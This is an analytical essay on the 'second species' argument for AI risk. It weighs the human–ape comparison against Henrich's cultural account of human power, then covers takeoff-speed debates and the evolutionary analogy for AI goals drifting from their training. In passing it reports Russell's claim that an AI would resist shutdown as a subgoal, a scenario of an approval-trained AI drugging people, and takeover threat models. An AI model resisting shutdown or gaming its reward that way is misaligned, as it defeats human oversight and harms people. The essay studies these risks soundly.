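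In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky explains more exactly how one mind can be more general than another. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as octopus intelligence is specialized in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answers with different ways of predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased.

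One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from what it has seen. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any tosses and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, it settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person notices the pattern and soon predicts each toss with near certainty.

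If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the person would have no advantage, and the theorem would be a good reason to doubt that anyone could have one. But the world has regularities, and a mind that can learn more kinds of them is more general in a useful sense. Yudkowsky thinks this is why humans could walk on the Moon and octopuses couldn't. Humans didn't evolve for the Moon, but what they had learned on Earth about how things behave still held there.

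This answers part of Brock's complaint by explaining what someone is ranking when they call one mind more general than another. It doesn't explain how the better learner gets power over people who resist. Ngo comes closer to explaining this when he predicts that AIs will surpass people at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control." Coordinating a society and developing advanced technology are such tasks, and researchers can test how well an AI does at parts of them. Brock's criticism is fair when applied to Musk's "million times more intelligence", which names no task, but it has less force against Ngo.

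### What the apes' fate is a case of

People use the comparison to support three claims that are easy to confuse: that greater intelligence can bring power, that whoever has the power would use it against others, and that the weaker party could not stop them.

Humans are an example of intelligence bringing power, leaving aside how much of that power comes from culture. But they don't show that more intelligence brings more power in general. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, as AI Impacts notes, but it isn't clear that they dominate moths in any sense. Perhaps intelligence makes little difference to dominance until a species can build up technology, and then makes an enormous difference. That would fit both elephants and humans, but it is hard to check because only one species has reached that point.

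Humans have also used their power in ways that hurt apes, which shows that such harm is possible. But the claim that AI *would* do the same is about probability, and one case is weak evidence of how another kind of mind would behave, since that depends on what the mind wants.

The ape example is weakest as evidence that the less intelligent side could not stop the more intelligent one. Apes didn't stop humans, but as far as anyone knows they never understood that there was anything to stop. Bostrom says chimpanzees "had reasons" to switch humanity off, but this is true only in the sense that doing so would have left them better off. They could not foresee what humans would become or meet to discuss it. People can do both with AI, and they have been discussing it for decades. The less intelligent party also doesn't always lose. In an example popularized by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton,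 a baby gets its mother to do a great deal for it.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have objected that intelligence doesn't make a creature want to dominate others. They argue that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals such as primates, that people who fear AI are projecting it onto machines, and that an AI with a different history would have no need of it.

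The usual reply is that apes lost out because humans cleared their forests for timber and farmland and hunted them for meat, not because humans wanted to dominate them. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes every species of gorilla, chimpanzee and orangutan as endangered or critically endangered, and habitat loss and hunting are among the main causes. AI Impacts also quotes a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. Altman was referring to dominance, but the same reasoning applies to land.

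Russell adds that a machine does not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot complete its objective once it is off. A Cato Institute review quotes him calling self-preservation "a useful subgoal of almost any original objective."

These replies show that an AI could harm people without wanting to rule them, but it would still need some motive. Humans took the apes' land because they had uses for it, and those uses grew as the human population grew. An AI that wanted only to finish translating a particular book would have little use for anybody's land. The argument therefore depends heavily on Ngo's claim that AIs will pursue large-scale goals, which is the claim he is least sure of and which the comparison with apes does not support.

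Musk has used the comparison on both sides of this dispute. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), describes an interview recorded in August and broadcast in October 2026, in which he said that AI might have little interest in controlling people, just as people don't usually go out of their way to bother chimpanzees in the forest. But in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates they pushed them into "a very small habitat." Both remarks are true, and together they make a good answer to LeCun and Pinker, because people seldom bother with chimpanzees but still cut down the forests where they live.

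### Apes that survive under human protection

Gorillas and chimpanzees still exist, and some people work hard to save them. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares talk about human superiority over animals but have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied in the comments that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of all primate species. The reader added that people's behavior suggests they have valued lumber and farmland more than the monkeys whose forests they cleared. On this view, monkeys survive in the wild mostly because people haven't yet wanted all the land.

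The history of humans and apes also shows that a dominant species can protect a weaker one. In 2018 the IUCN moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered", after their numbers had grown from about 680 in 2008 to more than 1,000. Conservationists, including rangers and vets, did much of the work, though humans didn't need the gorillas to recover in order to stay in power. But the recovery offers little reassurance about how often or how soon such protection comes, since the rescue came only after people had reduced the gorillas to a few hundred.

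Even the mountain gorillas have not regained control of their future, because they depend on governments to keep the parks open. The Cato Institute review quotes Russell as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow." The survival of apes is therefore a good objection to inferring from the comparison that AI will drive humans extinct, but not to inferring only that humans would lose control.

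Musk draws only the weaker conclusion in the *Economist* interview. He doubts that humans will stay in control, but he thinks the most likely outcome is "an age of amazing abundance". When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, he replied that the risk was "not zero". The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't support his optimism, since human power has not brought them abundance, but he may have other grounds for it.

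### Apes did not design humans

The ancestors of gorillas had no influence over what humans would want, but AI developers choose what to train a system to do, can test it before release, and can decide not to build it at all. The economist Edoardo Campanella, writing in the Taipei Times in 2024, warned that people risk creating a machine that outsmarts them "not by accident, but by design", but also saw hope in the fact that AI is a product of human ingenuity, which means humans can decide its future.

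This is the best objection to the comparison, and the people who made the comparison famous accept much of it. Bostrom grants that humans have the first move, and Russell proposed a way to avoid the gorilla problem. In Campanella's summary of Russell's proposal, an AI should care only about human objectives and give no weight to its own survival. It should always be unsure what those objectives are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would defer to people when in doubt instead of taking over. Russell evidently doesn't think greater intelligence must lead to control over humans, since his proposal would otherwise be pointless.

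They reply that engineers don't directly design the mind that training produces, because they choose the data and the training criterion but gradient descent sets the weights. Ngo argues that human desires are complex and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate, so developers should expect AIs to have goals that conflict with human ones by default. He says that whether such AIs would then gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them once deployed, and how well people cooperate politically and economically. None of these factors has a counterpart in the history of apes, so that history can't help predict how they will turn out.

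Cooperation matters because AI has many competing developers. Each can choose what its own system is for, or refuse to build it, but can't make that choice for the others. Musk told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which he thought had close to a monopoly on AI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, and he now thinks these events sped AI up, which he had not intended. He said of progress in AI and robots that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't."

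## Whether brains or culture gave humans their power

The comparison with apes assumes that humans owe their power to their intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disagrees in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He observes that people alone in the wild often fail to find food or build shelter, yet human groups have settled all over the world. He credits this spread to "collective brains", groups of people who learn from one another, and not to innate intelligence. Such groups build up cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve across generations until it goes beyond what one person could invent.

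One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they made into flour. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that removed most of the danger. Burke and Wills copied only part of the procedure, ate a great deal of nardoo and wasted away. Their brains were presumably as good as those of the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know the full procedure and had little chance of working it out in the time they had left.

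If human power comes mainly from culture, a machine that merely thought better than a person would not automatically have the power over people that people have over chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the essayist Magnus Vinding argues that humans made two advances over chimpanzees that cannot be repeated. They acquired symbolic language and the ability to improve on the technology they inherit. He calls each a "zero-to-one" difference. Chimpanzees have no physics and humans have some, so an AI could improve human physics but could not repeat that first step. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who similarly argues that goldfish can't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, but that people can think abstractly and so can learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

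The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds to AI Impacts' point that elephants don't clearly dominate moths. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them. The author suspects that some divide separates humans from all other animals, and leaves open whether another one separates humans from future AI. Several commenters suggested that the first divide comes from humans' ability to accumulate knowledge.

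### How recently humans became powerful

One of those comments quotes David Chapman, who writes in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that made people much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution.

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and industrialization about 250 years ago, so 96% of the species' history had passed before farming and about 99.9% before industrialization. The roughly ten generations since industrialization began are far too few for natural selection to have produced brains capable of modern industry.

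But Chapman goes too far when he puts early humans on a level with chimpanzees. Before anyone farmed, hunter-gatherers with fire, boats and sewn clothing had reached every continent except Antarctica, and they had probably helped drive many large mammals extinct. Chimpanzees have never spread beyond tropical Africa. It is also uncertain when brains became fully modern. The Moroccan skulls held brains about as large as ours but longer and lower. Simon Neubauer and colleagues compared fossil skulls in 2018 and found that the rounder modern shape appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, though nobody knows how the change in shape affected thought.

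Even by the latest of these dates, humans had modern brains more than 20,000 years before the first farms. The timing is therefore good evidence that culture explains the growth of human power since farming began, including the power to clear the apes' forests. It is weaker evidence about how humans first became more powerful than other apes, because brains and culture were both changing then.

### Apes and people in the same tests

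Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested whether humans are more intelligent in general or have a special talent for learning from others in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out causes. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and orangutans got 59%. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching someone demonstrate it. Children got about 74% of these right, and both ape species got about half that.

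In one social task, the experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. Children followed the example, whereas apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007). Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results contradict the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

The results don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Ten-year-old children would do far better than toddlers, but they have also had years of schooling, so their scores would reflect teaching as well as brain growth. Testing toddlers reduces this problem but doesn't show what the human brain would become later with little teaching. Unlike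 the children, the apes also had to learn from a different species. The same paper found that ravens, with far smaller brains, did about as well as great apes on similar tests, so animals can get similar scores without having similar minds.

A more famous experiment seemed to show that chimpanzees outdo people at a purely mental task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested three mothers and their three young. Numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touch screen, white squares then covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. When five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, too briefly to look around the screen, one of the young, Ayumu, got about 80% right, compared with about 40% for university students. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for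 numerals than human adults.

However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. In a later study, two people matched his accuracy after practising. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. The economist Jason Collins writes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that he had spread the original claim in 2012, not knowing that it already had no basis. Ayumu was also not typical. Discover reported that his mother, Ai, did worse than the students, and Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* notes that chimpanzees and people had similar scores overall.

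The claim still appears in Vinding's essay and in Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), an overview of Henrich's book. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, mentions another contest that chimpanzees often win, matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so being unpredictable helps. Chimpanzees settled on the mathematically best strategy faster than people did. Collins nevertheless doubted that humans have no advantage in "raw brain power". Henrich's explanation requires only that the mental differences between individual humans and chimpanzees are too small to account for the difference in power, not that chimpanzees are better at anything.

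### Brains that can sustain a culture

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. It has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated total of around 28 billion for chimpanzees. But neuron counts alone don't predict power. African elephants have about 257 billion, most of them in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Long-finned pilot whales have more neurons than humans even in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and planning. Elephants and some whales also pass on skills, but whales live in water, where it would be nearly impossible to discover fire.

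Neanderthals are a closer test of whether a large brain is enough. Their brains were at least as large as those of living people, and they used fire and made complex stone tools, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread through Europe. Those who favour culture can point out that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which would have had more trouble keeping and improving skills. Small groups are also more vulnerable to inbreeding and bad luck, however skilled their members are. Neanderthal brains also had a different shape and may have worked differently, which those who favour brains can cite in reply. Brain size alone therefore did not guarantee success, but we can't tell from the Neanderthals what else was needed.

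Culture without the right brain is not enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee called Gua at home with their son Donald, who was about the same age. Over nine months she learned to obey many spoken requests and to use a spoon, but she never learned to speak. Chimpanzees have trouble making speech sounds, so later researchers taught some of them signs instead. Those chimpanzees learned many signs but never came close to a child's command of language. Children must therefore inherit something that lets them absorb so much from the people around them.

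Wild apes also have traditions. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* (2016) notes that social learning influences several kinds of tool use among chimpanzees and orangutans, but that the evidence for imitation and teaching is weak. The study found that young children come up with much of this tool use unaided, which suggests that one individual can invent it alone.

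Later work has made the difference between apes and humans look less absolute. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported an experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball in. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the procedure after seeing it done. Chimpanzees can therefore learn from others a skill they don't discover by themselves. Also in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic records of past migration with behaviour at 35 chimpanzee study sites. Techniques that use several tools together were the most closely tied to past contact between populations, as would be expected if chimpanzees rarely invented them and migrants spread them. Neither study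 found a long series of improvements like the one that led from stone axes to steel ones.

The researcher Kliesch has proposed that humans' heavy reliance on others begins in infancy. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore, but a human baby is alert for months before it can go anywhere, so it watches the people who look after it. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, describes this hypothesis as an elegant explanation of why humans become "hypersocial" learners and other great apes more individual ones.

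A modest improvement in copying can make a great difference to what a group retains. Suppose that only one learner in each generation picks up a skill, and copies it correctly with probability *p*. The skill then lasts on average for

1 / (1 − *p*)

generations. It lasts two generations if *p* is 0.5, ten if *p* is 0.9 and twenty if *p* is 0.95. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.55 adds less than a quarter of a generation, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. Richard Ngo uses the last of these comparisons in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to suggest that culture might suddenly become much more useful once a species is good enough at learning. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. A species might be able to pass on fishing long before it could pass on house-building, so the number of skills it retains could still grow smoothly.

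Brains and culture have probably improved each other. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) found evidence in great apes that animals must be smart to sustain culture and that culture makes them smarter. Henrich himself argues that culture changed human biology. Cooked food, for example, let people manage with smaller guts and feed larger brains, which could then learn more. Somebody also has to come up with the ideas that others copy. As *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* puts it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." So culture explains how humans gained so much power with the brains they had, but the brains mattered too.

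### What evolution was selecting for

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees also comes up in a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to vastly greater ones. Their ancestors separated only about six million years ago, and some writers infer that AI could improve just as abruptly. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that gradual progress is more likely, because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first.

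In Christiano's explanation of the human case, evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. It favoured whatever helped individual chimpanzees leave descendants, and those who passed on knowledge gained little by doing so. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at building a civilization, but that selection didn't favour. Qualities that nobody is optimizing can change very suddenly as a side effect of other changes. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve more smoothly.

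Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. It means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. His point is about how abruptly AI would become powerful, not whether it could take control, so someone who accepts it can still accept the second species argument. That person would expect strong but less capable systems to change the world before the most dangerous ones exist.

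Christiano adds that a good alternative explanation limits how much the human case can prove. Suppose someone thinks that, even if AI progress will be smooth, evolution had a 50% chance of producing a jump like the human one, because it wasn't aiming at intelligence. Seeing that jump can then at most double their odds that AI will jump too. Odds of one to four would rise to at most one to two, which is an increase in probability from 20% to about 33%.

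When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He agreed that evolution wasn't aimed at making anything useful, but thought its history was still evidence about the possible designs of minds. Natural selection made humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape, and the resulting brain, which had evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, could eventually learn to build nuclear plants. So with some designs, one can "move a bump and get a lump of capability". Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of the human impact.

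Henrich's work weakens this argument. If the added genes mainly made people better at learning from one another, much of the "lump" came later, as culture accumulated. Language models train on that accumulated culture from the start, so they can't repeat the jump from almost no culture to a great deal of it. They could still make some other jump, for instance if a new method made them much better at using what they had read.

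Ngo thought Christiano's explanation plausible but far from fully convincing. He considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills, and roughly estimated the probability that each was the most important. He gave 40% to such skills being of little use to animals without stronger general and social abilities, 45% to evolution not having selected for them directly, and 15% to their being too complex for such animals to acquire. Only the second reason fits Christiano's view well. Ngo also doubted that people would do much better than evolution at finding simple improvements. For example, AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook a good idea for years, it can cause a jump when somebody uses it on much larger computers.

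In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the researcher Rohin Shah replied that the important difference is what evolution and people select for, not how clever either of them is. He imagined studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra quickly because he already knew so much mathematics. Anyone who measured only his algebra would see a sudden jump, but he wouldn't have been neglecting algebra by mistake, because he had been trying to learn physics. This is a good defence of Christiano as long as developers can measure the abilities that matter. Ngo thinks it is quite possible that they will instead train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that other abilities follow, in which case those abilities could appear as suddenly as Shah's algebra.

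### How much intelligence gives one individual

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) asks how much power intelligence gives an individual. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of many people, including Alice, and hardly at all from his own. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers.

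Within one society, very intelligent people don't have vastly more power than others either. Grace cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Building the atomic bomb took the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person to invent better weapons alone than a whole society can. Its power would also depend on what people let it do, since it might have no legal rights, wages or position of authority.

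Yudkowsky answered Chollet that people are too alike for comparisons between them to show what a very different mind could do. Grace and Vinding both reply with evidence from chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. Vinding gives ratings of about 300 for an early beginner, 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen's record and perhaps 3,600 for a perfect player. On those figures, the human range is several times as wide as the gap between Carlsen's record and perfect play. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

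Chess supports Grace and Vinding less than this suggests. Elo ratings measure how often players beat each other, not how much their ability differs, and a game with fixed rules may have a much lower ceiling than science or politics. The ceiling of 3,600 is also only an estimate. A player at that ceiling would beat Carlsen in nearly every game, despite being only 700 Elo points ahead. By the standard formula, Carlsen could expect less than 2% of the points available in their games.

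Grace also makes an exception for achievements that depend on the best single mind, where adding weaker ones doesn't help. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and none can solve a ten, the first AI to solve a ten outdoes all of humanity at that task, though it is only slightly better than the best person. Her examples are a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman AI would quickly take over. They are less reassuring about a large number of AIs working together, which she accepts could make great progress.

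### Machines that inherit human culture

Unlike Alice, an AI can learn from what people have already written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass humans at absorbing recorded information and coordinating. She concludes that the usual account of human success is probably wrong, but AIs may be in an even better position than it implies.

Software can also be copied. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. If developers add what one copy learns to the shared model, every later copy has it without further teaching. In the formula above, *p* is very close to 1. Large groups of AI agents had also begun to coordinate by 2026.

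Changing one premise can therefore save the second species argument from Henrich's criticism. Instead of "the more intelligent species gains control", the premise would be that control goes to whoever is best at accumulating knowledge and acting on it together. Vinding would reply that humans already do both, so an AI could at most do them faster or better. But differences of degree have helped some humans conquer others. In 1914, European states and their former colonies controlled most of the Earth's land, though the people they conquered had the same kind of brains and cumulative cultures of their own. Disease, local allies and political divisions helped the conquerors, but so did ships, guns and ways of organizing large numbers of people. If culture can give one group of humans so much power over another, an AI would not need a new zero-to-one step to become dangerous.

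The revised argument depends on factors the original left out. Much human knowledge isn't written down, and people pick it up from habits, apprenticeships and the design of the machines they use. Another commenter adds that a large language model would have achieved little in 1950, even with the necessary computing power, because there was no internet for it to learn from. An AI would also need permission or some other means to use factories, money and laboratories. Its advantage over people will be smaller where they are free to use the same systems as tools.

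### Findings that would favor brains or culture

Ngo and Shah discussed a hypothetical test in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected steady progress, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a jump like the one humans made. Breeding only for accurate copying could help to separate the effects of brains and culture. If the monkeys then improved their techniques from one generation to the next, without getting better at solving new problems alone, culture would look like the main cause of human power. If they only preserved the same few tricks, individual intelligence would look more important.

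Nobody is going to run that experiment, but researchers could extend the one in Zambia by letting chimpanzees learn a technique from trained animals and pass it on several times, with a chance to improve it at each step. If the chimpanzees built up a series of improvements that none of them makes alone, that would suggest that apes mainly lack the right conditions for culture. Fossil and archaeological evidence could also help. A difference in brains would be more likely if Neanderthals developed new techniques more slowly than *Homo sapiens* even in large, well-connected populations. If both groups developed techniques at the same pace whenever their numbers were similar, population and culture would be the better explanation.

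AI systems allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can change one thing at a time. They could give a stronger and a weaker model the same documents, tools and number of copies, and have both work on long projects against human opponents. They could then keep one model and vary what it can read and how many copies can share their results. If the stronger model's advantage stayed large when both had little to read and no other copies to work with, that would favour the view that intelligence itself brings power. If that advantage mostly disappeared, and a weaker model with many documents and many copies working together beat a stronger one working alone, that would favour Henrich's view.

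## The view that evolution shows optimization can produce unintended goals

People who expect an AI's goals to conflict with human ones usually argue from evolution rather than from the comparison with apes, which gives no reason to expect such a conflict. They argue that billions of years of selection for fitness produced people who mostly don't care how common their genes become, so AI developers can't assume that a system's goals will match what its training rewards.

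### How the argument works

Hubinger and colleagues explain why this could happen in any optimizing process. When two goals earn the same score, as in their maze with red doors, training tends to produce whichever is easier to produce. Often that is a proxy, a goal that usually accompanies the training criterion but differs from it. A proxy may take less computation to pursue, and it may be simpler to specify in terms of what the system can sense. For example, a baby that stubs its toe feels pain and pulls back. If it cared only about its fitness, it would have to work out how a sore toe affects its chances of leaving descendants, a calculation too hard for most adults.

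Evolution also had to produce useful behaviour long before any brain could understand it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of squirrels. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread without any squirrel needing to know that winter was coming. A squirrel that planned its hoard in order to have offspring might do better, since real squirrels seem to lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide. But planning takes a brain that can connect winter, eating and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter without one.

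Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and the concept of inclusive fitness for even less time. Evolution could hardly have made people's ancestors want something that none of them could think about. This explains why humans started out with goals other than fitness, but not why they kept them. Biologists have understood inclusive fitness since the 1960s and don't seem to have adopted it as a goal. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, concludes that optimizing hard for a criterion, even an exact and simple one, doesn't give the resulting mind that criterion as a goal.

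Few biologists would dispute this description of humans, but people disagree about what it implies. Another essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, describes people as carrying out the adaptations that helped their ancestors, whether or not those adaptations still help. A commenter on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) says that evolutionary psychologists have held this view since the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that animals choose whatever maximizes their fitness. They proposed instead that minds contain many specialized adaptations, which respond to things that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates and kin.

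### Sugar and sucralose

Natural selection gave humans a sweet receptor on the tongue and connected it to the brain's reward circuitry. Newborns like sweet tastes before anyone could have taught them to. Cats, which eat almost nothing but meat, have a broken copy of one of the receptor's genes and are indifferent to sugar, so the liking evidently depends on what a species' ancestors ate. People learn from experience which foods are sweet, where to get them, and which brand of cola they prefer.

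For human ancestors, sweetness was a good guide to energy because it came mostly from ripe fruit and honey. People who wanted sweetness would have eaten much the same things as people who wanted energy, so selection had little opportunity to favour those who wanted energy. Cheap refined sugar made sweetness a worse guide, since most people who can buy it already have enough to eat. Sucralose, which chemists in London discovered in 1976, is about 600 times as sweet as sugar but provides practically no energy, and people buy it because it combines the two.

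On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology improved. In AI Frontiers' version of this story, developers train an AI system by rewarding it when people express approval, and the system later discovers that it can get more expressions of approval by drugging people.

Sucralose is strong evidence that people want the sweet taste itself, but it doesn't do much to show that this desire leaves them with fewer descendants. In a country with too much food, someone who switches from sugar to sucralose may be healthier for it. Even sugar harms people mostly through illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, which tend to come after they have had their children. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* says that eating only the tastiest foods makes it harder to find a mate and have children. Severe obesity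 does reduce fertility, but sugar hasn't drastically reduced human reproduction. AI Frontiers' other example, the peacock's tail, doesn't show that peacocks end up with fewer descendants either. The tail makes a peacock easier for predators to catch, but it also attracts mates, and selection favoured it because on balance it increased fitness.

### Contraception

Contraception comes closer to a real conflict with fitness. Selection favoured sexual desire and attachment to babies, but also wants that compete with children for time and energy, such as status and comfort. People form their ideas about how many children to have, and whether a career matters more, after birth. Later, fewer children died, so parents no longer needed five or six births to see two or three grow up. Schooling made children expensive, and the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, made it much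 easier to have sex without having children.

The pill explains only part of the fall in birth rates, which began in France in the late eighteenth century and had spread to most of Europe by the early twentieth. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. These methods were very old, but many more couples now wanted small families.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that people have always limited the size of their families. Infanticide requires no technology, because a newborn will die if nobody looks after it. He quotes a book on the anthropology of childhood, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. In a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want few children because they have to carry small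 ones from camp to camp, while farmers tend to want more because they can put children to work. Sotala argues that evolution gave people several desires and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances, and that people still weigh them this way. A commenter replied that foragers probably still had enough children to replace themselves, which many modern populations do not.

Small families reduced fitness in at least one modern society. Parents with fewer children can give each one more food, schooling and money, which could help those children have more children of their own. In 2012, Anna Goodman and colleagues tested whether this makes up for the smaller family, using records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Having fewer children improved the descendants' education and income but reduced their number. Small families may have increased fitness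 in some other societies, and spacing births certainly helps infants survive.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares used this history to support his prediction of a sharp left turn, in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize far but its alignment does not. An AI might behave well in training because its impulses happen to suit the training, much as hunger suited apes. If it then quickly becomes good at reasoning about physics, engineering and people, it can see ways to satisfy those impulses that training never tested, and in Soares's words "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow".

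The hypothesis needs a reason why abilities would carry over to new conditions better than goals do, and Yudkowsky offers one in *AGI Ruin*. Experience corrects false beliefs. Someone who overestimates how much weight a bridge can bear will find out when it collapses. Reasoning well about bridges is also much like reasoning well about diseases, so a mind that gets better at one will often get better at the other. Experience doesn't correct goals in the same way, because someone who would rather paint than raise children hasn't made a mistake that they could discover. Selection acts against that preference only over generations, and it can't change the person who has it.

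Yudkowsky thinks human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness in roughly this way. He notes that the divergence came near the end of a 50,000-year period of rapid development, when contraception and much else arrived too fast for natural selection to respond, and that farming, which began about 40,000 years into that period, did not cause it. Anyone who checked on humans before about 1750 would have found them leaving about as many descendants as they could feed, and might have concluded that they were safe to leave alone. AI developers who test a weak system could be similarly misled about a strong one.

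The history of birth rates supports only part of this. Europe's birth rates fell over more than a century, which was far too fast for natural selection to reverse but slow enough for governments to notice and worry about. The fall is a good precedent for goals diverging from the training criterion faster than the original process can realign them, but a worse one for a failure that comes without warning. The suddenness of the rise in human abilities is also disputed, since Christiano would attribute it to evolution not having selected for those abilities.

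### Selection with technology held fixed

Perhaps people act against their genetic fitness only because their environment changed faster than their genes. Joe Carlsmith considers what would happen if selection kept acting on humans for a very long time while technology stayed the same. Contraceptives would still exist, but nobody would invent anything new that separated desire from reproduction.

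A textbook example that Sotala reproduces suggests how fast selection can work. Two genotypes, with fitnesses of 4 and 3, each start as half the population. After seven generations, the fitter one makes up almost 90%. By the same arithmetic, if one person in a thousand had an inherited disposition that led them to have a third more surviving children than everyone else, people with that disposition would be half the population after 24 generations, or roughly 700 years. It would take longer in reality, because dispositions are only partly inherited and the advantage would change as the culture did. But a hundred thousand years would probably be enough to fill the world with people who badly wanted large families.

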